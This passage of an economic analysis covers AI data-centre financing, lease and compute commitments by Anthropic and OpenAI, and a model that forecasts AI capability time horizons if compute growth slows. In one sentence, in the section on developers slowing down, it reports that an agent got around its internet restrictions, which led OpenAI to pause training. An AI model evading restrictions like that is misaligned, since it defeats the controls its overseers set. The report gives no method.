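Other borrowing doesn't appear in the hyperscalers' debt. Suppose a company rents a $10 billion data centre for 15 years at $1.2 billion a year. Its free cash flow falls by only $1.2 billion in the first year, but it has promised to pay $18 billion in total. The landlord may have borrowed most of the $10 billion and would rely on the rent to repay its lenders.

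Commitments to future leases have become very large. At the end of September 2026, Meta owed $355.7 billion on leases that had not yet begun, more than twice its capex for the year. Alphabet owed $85.2 billion on such leases at the end of June. To judge a hyperscaler's finances, we therefore have to add future lease payments to its debt and consider how much of its future cash those payments will take.

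Meta's Hyperion project is a two-gigawatt data centre costing around $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Meta originally owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it. IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* describes roughly $27 billion of debt for a Meta-linked project, apparently this one, held by separate companies to keep it off Meta's balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh expects debt to cover 70 to 80% of the cost of most such buildings and power systems. At 75% debt, a 10% fall in the property's value wipes out 40% of the owners' stake, and a 25% fall wipes out all of it.

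He also cites a Morgan Stanley projection that outside capital will fund more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' computing from 2025 to 2028. Much of that outside capital would be private credit, loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers. *After the AI Bubble Bursts*, published by Social Europe, notes that pension funds and insurance companies supply most of the money for private credit.

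Lenders already treat some borrowers as risky. In late July, the price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, implied about a 50% chance that it would default within five years. This is a warning about smaller builders and about how the market would treat a hyperscaler's partners if demand weakened. It is weak evidence about Microsoft or Alphabet, which have large profits from other businesses.

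Suppliers also finance their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns shares that it values at $10 billion, while its net cash outlay is only $3 billion. No outside customer has paid for anything yet. Both companies do well if customers come later, but if they don't, the chipmaker loses the value of its shares in the developer and a buyer for its chips at the same time.

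In November, Anthropic raised $26 billion privately, partly from its suppliers, enough to pay for about eight months of compute at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic had enough cash to buy the compute without this money, so supplier financing doesn't explain its spending. A developer with less cash might depend on such investments to buy chips, so its orders would be better evidence of demand after subtracting them.

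### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A hyperscaler can justify a data centre with customer contracts, and some of the largest are with AI developers. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by almost $400 billion. Reuters reported $518 billion from the prospectus, while Tom's Hardware added up the contracts named in that document and got $782–807 billion. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* cites a later *Financial Times* total of 9,100 billion Swedish kronor, or about $900 billion at the exchange rate implied by its other figures.

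The first two totals can be reconciled by starting with the contracts that are hardest to leave and adding the others in turn:

| Contracts | Amount | Running total | Can Anthropic avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft, and Broadcom leases | $430.6 billion | $430.6 billion | Only in cases such as default or a supplier's serious breach |
| Nscale and Lambda | $85.9 billion | $516.5 billion | Mainly if the supplier fails to deliver |
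| AMD | $20 billion or more | $536.5 billion | Not without a serious breach, but the amount isn't fixed |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | $657 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Further Google-designed chips, 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion (estimated) | $782–807 billion | Depends on the capacity that suppliers make available |

Reuters probably counted only the first two rows, since the second running total is very close to $518 billion. The later figure of about $900 billion may include contracts that the prospectus mentions without describing, or ones signed since.

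Over half of the largest total is therefore due even if demand is lower than expected. The Google and Amazon contracts set minimum payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the compute. The SpaceXAI contract provides most of the flexibility. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is in place. SpaceXAI accounts for about $37 billion of that, so leaving that contract would cut the average to about $66 billion. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, and its third-quarter compute bill was about $40 billion at an annual rate.

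Suppose a developer expects $300 billion of revenue and signs contracts to spend half of it on compute. If revenue reaches only $150 billion, the developer will owe all of it under those contracts. Dario Amodei has called compute Anthropic's biggest business dilemma, and warns that buying too much could overstretch the company's finances.

The sellers also bear this risk. OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by 2030, according to 정, which brings the two developers' plans to more than $1.6 trillion. In April, Google's cloud business reported a backlog of over $460 billion in contracted revenue it had yet to record, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. The value of a backlog depends on whether its customers can pay, and Van Nieuwerburgh points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a public credit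 rating.

### Wages as a ceiling on returns

The case for continued growth depends on AI replacing labour, which receives about 60% of US output. That output is about $31 trillion a year, according to ColoradoBiz. If it grows 5% a year in dollar terms, total pay will be about $25 trillion in 2032, and Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion would be 14% of that pay. If AI did the work at half the cost of the people it replaced, it would have to take over work that earns 28% of all pay. Foreign sales and new uses would lower these shares.

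Two well-known forecasts of advanced AI use similar reasoning. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of US GDP. With GDP now at $31 trillion and growing 3% a year, the cost would take about 18 years to reach that limit. Training costs have instead grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, and at that rate they would reach it in less than five years.

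In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could take over economic work, investment speeds up once AI can do enough useful work to convince investors of its potential, and levels off as it takes up a large enough share of the economy. This fits recent events better than a steady doubling every two years, since capex accelerated after AI products began to sell. Neither forecast shows that returns will be high enough, because both assume that investors will pay for larger training runs if the expected gains are large, and then estimate what the runs would achieve.

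The wages AI could replace are also only an upper limit on what customers might pay. If several developers can do a $100,000 job with AI, competition may push the price down to $5,000, and most of the benefit goes to customers. The economy could then gain enormously while data centre owners lose money. Bain also doubts that the benefit in existing markets is that large, and argues that productivity gains there won't pay for the investment without entirely new markets.

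Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work out how large a boom would justify today's investment. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* explains that in the Wachters' model a boom raises the return on capital, so companies that expect one build data centres in advance. More building therefore implies that they expect a larger boom. Investment shows what managers believe, provided they are investing for profit and not from fear of falling behind. It isn't independent evidence that they are right, since telecoms executives were similarly optimistic in 2000 and were wrong.

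### Railways, telecoms and chips

Successive drafts of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper compare the AI buildout with earlier ones in the United States:

| Buildout | Period | Average share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.1% |
| Telecoms | From the mid-1990s | Just over 1% |
| AI data centres | 2025–2032, projected | 3.2% |

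These shares are rough. The AI figure was 2.8% in March, 3.6% in September and 3.2% in October, and the highway figure fell from 1.6% to 1.1%. The AI figure also includes years of spending that hasn't happened. Juniewicz measured actual AI-related investment for Epoch AI and found that it was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026 (*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, 2026). Telecoms capex reached about 1.2% of GDP in 2000 (Smith, *Will data centers crash the economy?*, 2025).

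The Panic of 1873 bankrupted railway owners, and telecoms investment collapsed after 2000. Both technologies proved as useful as their promoters had claimed, but revenue came too late for many investors. Cummings expects something similar for AI, with trillions of dollars in eventual profits arriving too slowly to justify current spending.

A crash doesn't necessarily end a buildout. The two decades in which US railway investment averaged 2.2% of GDP include the crash of 1873 and the depression that followed. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* lists other investment booms that ended in corrections, including US canals in the 1830s and British railways in the 1840s. We can't estimate how often booms end in corrections from a list of ones that did, though, and some large buildouts, such as highways and electrification, lasted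 for decades.

The hyperscalers began with far more cash than the telecoms companies did, and cash from their operations still covers 88% of their capex in 2026. But track and fibre remained useful for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply and wait for demand. By contrast, about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is equipment that may last only five years, so an owner whose customers arrive five years late may have to replace it.

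### How many years of growth are left

If capex grows faster than the economy, it must eventually reach whatever share of GDP investors and lenders will tolerate. The time this takes is:

years = ln(limit / current share) / ln(growth factor of capex / growth factor of GDP)

The five companies' $801 billion equals 2.6% of US GDP. With GDP growing 5% a year in dollar terms, we get:

| Yearly growth in capex | Years to reach 5% of GDP | Years to reach 10% of GDP |
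|---|---|---|
| 93%, as forecast for 2026 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 42%, the average for 2020–2026 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 16%, from a Goldman Sachs baseline | 6.7 | 13.7 |

The slowest rate comes from Goldman Sachs, which uses Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales to project AI capex of $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. Some of the $801 billion goes on data centres abroad or on things other than AI, so Juniewicz's 0.8% would be a more appropriate starting share for US investment in AI alone. Starting there adds only about two years at 93% growth.

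A limit of 10% of GDP is generous. Windfall Trust reports that capex of $1.09 trillion in 2027 would be about 19% of all US private fixed investment, which includes every new factory, office and house. Capex at 10% of GDP would be more than half. Builders would also need electricity, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that securing a grid connection and permits can take several years. If AI made the economy grow much faster, capex could keep growing for longer without taking a larger share of GDP, but the faster economic growth would have to come before investors lost patience.

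The present pace therefore can't last much beyond 2028, and financial analysts expect it to end sooner. In Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*, Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo says most investors now agree that AI capex will probably slow meaningfully in 2028, and Pantheon Macroeconomics expects hyperscalers' capex growth to moderate in 2027. Slower growth would still leave spending very high. Alphabet has said its capex will rise considerably in 2027.

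## Forecasting capability if compute growth slows

Analysts expect investment in data centres to slow around 2028, which would also slow the growth of developers' compute. The effect on capability growth would depend on whether software progress slowed as well. Compute has grown quickly for as long as anyone has measured modern AI capability, so nobody has observed such a slowdown and forecasts of its effect have to rely on models.

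### What could slow compute

Money is the most obvious limit on compute growth, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that it is unlikely to be the immediate one. OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), but lenders have so far been willing to cover such gaps. Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind chips and buildings for Anthropic, much of it backed by Broadcom and Google.

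Power may be harder to get. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier, and the company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean growing 2.5 times a year instead of 3. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity?* quotes Alphabet's chief executive as saying in February 2026 that constraints on power, land and supply chains kept him up at night. Intel's chief executive expected no relief until 2028.

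The supply of chips and the memory they need limits how fast the industry as a whole can grow. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that their share was 15–20% at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 80% in about five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

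Recent evidence on the chip shortage is mixed. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Customers renewing long rentals of its older chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). But NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes unsold servers and says some multi-year rents fell 30–40% within weeks. Lower rents let developers rent more compute now, but they also give owners less reason to build more.

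Construction takes longer as projects get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from 2025, gives these estimates:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
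| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. These delays accumulate if investors wait to see the results of one expansion before paying for the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year, and at that pace would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. But each 2.2-fold step adds about a third of a year to the lead time. If the first step takes 1 year, the next ones take about 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years, and OpenAI would reach $1 trillion around 2035.

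Longer lead times have not slowed the largest projects yet. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and OpenAI expected to triple its compute spending in 2026. Chip production may also allow several more years of growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated that the chips available in 2030 could support a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. That would allow training compute to grow by a factor of about 4 a year from GPT-4's level in 2023, or 3 to 5 across the range.

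Developers can also slow down on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. By 17 November Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the September pause did not delay new models for long. Suppliers keep installing chips during a pause, so a developer may have more compute when it resumes than when it stopped.

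Government limits on compute can redistribute it as well as reduce it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries to have licences to buy advanced American chips if they supply substantial computing capacity to Chinese customers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that thousands of Nvidia B300 chips then came up for sale. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly rent of a B300 fell from $7.72 to $7.19 in November but was still 58% higher than a year earlier. The rule may therefore slow Chinese developers while making compute cheaper for their American rivals.

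### A model linking time horizons to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons grew at a steady rate, and so did developers' compute. The model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

- Y is the time horizon at 50% success.
- C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments.
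- A is the efficiency of algorithms, so AC is effective compute.
- F is a function that converts effective compute into a time horizon.
- t is time in years.
- λ sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Both are greater than zero.

The first equation makes capability depend on compute and algorithms. In the second, algorithms improve only through experiments, so extra researchers don't help unless they also have more compute.

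The growth rate of a quantity is the rate at which its logarithm rises. The link between time horizons and compute follows in four steps:

1. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. By the first equation, Y grows at γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, progress speeds up, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The rate therefore settles where the two grow equally fast, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
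3. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β)g.
4. Both trends were steady from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The ratio λ/β has the same role as r, the returns to software research. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Multiplying 0.454 by (1 + 0.95) gives 0.89. If compute grows 4-fold a year, the time horizon should grow by a factor of 4^0.89, or about 3.4, each year. It would double every 6.8 months, which is very close to METR's long-run trend.

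### The projections and OpenAI's larger plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, which runs to 2030, and assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its past pace until around 2028 and then slows.

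If compute growth slows, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay would be longer at 80% success, at seven years, because models reach that level later and more of the progress has to happen after compute slows. For the same reason, a slowdown in 2028 would barely affect milestones that models are close to reaching now.

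OpenAI's plans have grown since that forecast, which The Information reported under a headline about a $350 billion computing cost. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, that figure was reportedly set to rise to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation that month included an $856 billion plan, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That plan covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

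Larger spending totals don't necessarily prevent a slowdown, because the model depends on how fast spending grows, not its level. OpenAI's president said it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. From that level, spending has to grow only 1.65-fold a year to reach a five-year total of $856 billion. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much compute every year, OpenAI's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 4-fold recently. In the model, this lengthens the doubling time of the time horizon from 7 months to about 11. With a total of $600 billion, it lengthens to nearly 13 months.

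OpenAI hasn't yet signed contracts for all of this. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimate that its disclosed agreements amount to $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). To reach that peak from $50 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow 1.3 times a year. The estimate would rise with new agreements and fall with construction delays or cancellations.

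### Testing the assumptions

Compute and the time horizon both rose steadily over the same years, so their trends can't show that compute causes the time horizon to grow. That causal link is an assumption built into the model's equations, and the trends are used only to set the parameter values.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the effect of compute on time horizon separately by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family used nearly the same algorithms throughout, so differences in time horizon should mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. This supports a steady return to compute over about four orders of magnitude, but they inferred most of the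 time horizons from other benchmarks and tested only two model families.

The return to compute also seemed to fall as models got larger. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the fit improved slightly and the forecast delays grew, with the delay to a one-week time horizon rising from two years to seven. A shortage of data could reduce returns further. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP might need 400 trillion tokens of text. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, has 240 trillion, though developers can reuse text several times.

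Including human researchers in the model changes the forecast little. Whitfill and colleagues gave labour two-thirds of the weight in research and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut the growth rate of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff would grow more slowly than compute had, so they could make up for only a small part of the loss.

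AI systems that do AI research could change the forecast much more, but the model excludes them. If research effort rises in step with software efficiency, E becomes AE in the second equation, and the long-run growth rate of software changes from λ/β times that of compute to λ/(β − λ) times. With λ/β at 0.95, the multiple rises from 0.95 to 19. If λ/β were above 1, software progress would speed up even with compute fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that there is a good chance compute would not block this kind of feedback. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model stops applying if such feedback begins.

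Some results outside the original forecast fit the model. Its equations imply that software improved about 3.5-fold a year, which is within the range of other estimates, although the 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen at a steady pace since September 2024, while training compute appears to have grown at a steady rate.

The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 doesn't fit the model. With the model's estimated values, compute would have to grow about 13-fold a year for the time horizon to grow 10-fold a year, and about 25-fold for it to grow 17-fold. OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold in both 2024 and 2025. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, but spread over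 two years, that would reduce 10-fold annual growth only to about 9-fold. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute is also hard to reconcile with the model.

If reinforcement learning caused a one-time jump, the model might still describe growth afterward. A time horizon that grows 10-fold a year for two years, instead of 3.4-fold, ends up almost 9 times as long. That lead equals about 1.8 years of growth at the old rate, or 3.5 years at half that rate, so the jump would offset much of the delay from a compute slowdown.

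Even if we could accurately forecast when AI will reach a one-month time horizon, we would not know when it could replace an employee for a month. METR (2026) warns that a model's 50% time horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to it, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. A working month is about 167 hours, ten times the longest time horizon that METR can reliably measure with its current tasks.

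### Three cases over four years

To see how much the software assumption matters, suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of 10 hours. The developer's compute has grown 4-fold a year and its software efficiency 3-fold. Over the next four years, its compute keeps growing 4-fold a year, slows to 2-fold a year, or stops growing.

If software progress is independent of compute, it continues at 3-fold a year in every case. If it is proportional to compute growth, then when compute growth halves, software progress slows to the square root of 3, or about 1.7-fold a year, and when compute growth stops, so does software progress. The table converts effective compute into a time horizon using γ = 0.454.

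| Compute growth | Software progress | Gain in compute | Gain in software | Gain in effective compute | Time horizon after four years | Years to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Either assumption | 256× | 81× | 20,736× | 910 hours | 2.5 |
| Halves | Independent | 16× | 81× | 1,296× | 260 hours | 3.5 |
| Halves | Proportional | 16× | 9× | 144× | 95 hours | 5.0 |
| Stops | Independent | 1× | 81× | 81× | 74 hours | 5.6 |
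| Stops | Proportional | 1× | 1× | 1× | 10 hours | Never |

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the two assumptions lead to the same forecasts. If compute growth halves, the forecasts of effective compute differ by a factor of 9 and those of the time horizon by a factor of 2.7. If compute growth stops, the forecasts of effective compute differ by a factor of 81, and the time horizon either reaches almost two working weeks or doesn't grow, depending on the assumption.

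The last row is too pessimistic under the model's own equations, because the proportional rule gives only the eventual growth rate. A developer whose compute stops growing still has all its chips and can keep running experiments, so progress would continue, though it would slow sharply and keep slowing. If experiment compute had been growing 4-fold a year, the developer's total use to date would equal about 0.72 years of use at the current rate. Four more years at that rate would multiply the total by 6.5. If λ is 1 and software had been improving 3-fold a year, software efficiency would rise 4.4-fold over those four years, and the time horizon would reach about 20 hours.

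When compute growth halves, the same correction raises the software gain from 9-fold to 15-fold and the time horizon from 95 hours to about 120. The forecasts under the two software assumptions still differ widely, though by less than the table suggests. Feedback from AI researchers could raise the results above even those in the independent case.

### Why a slowdown could appear late

Developers' compute would not stop growing as soon as their orders did. Suppose the compute delivered each year has grown 2.5-fold annually, and that buyers then freeze their spending on new orders. Deliveries in the first year come from orders already placed. After that, they grow only because a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. If nobody retires old chips, the installed stock grows as follows, in units of the compute delivered in the year before the freeze:

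| Year after the freeze | Compute delivered | Installed stock at year-end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.5× |
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.9× |
| 3 | 5.6 | 13.4 | 1.7× |
| 4 | 8.3 | 21.7 | 1.6× |

The stock's growth does not slow in the first year after buyers freeze their spending. After four years, the stock is 13 times as large as it was at the start of the freeze, compared with 39 times if there had been no freeze.

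Real deliveries would be less regular, but some are already scheduled well ahead. Lenders financing Anthropic's leased chips expect to pay out the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, reaching roughly $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic stopped ordering chips today, its compute would keep growing as those systems arrived.

Developers could also hide a slowdown by giving training a larger share of their compute. In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that this could keep training compute growing 5-fold a year for another one or two years, even if total compute grew more slowly. Suppose a developer's total compute grows only 2-fold a year and training uses 10% of it. Raising that share to 25% and then to 62.5% would keep training compute growing 5-fold for two years. In the third year, training compute could grow at most 3.2-fold, and only if the developer left no compute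 for experiments or customers.

Training and testing a new model adds more months, so capability scores might not show the slowdown until about two years after chip orders stopped growing. New orders and construction starts would show it much sooner.
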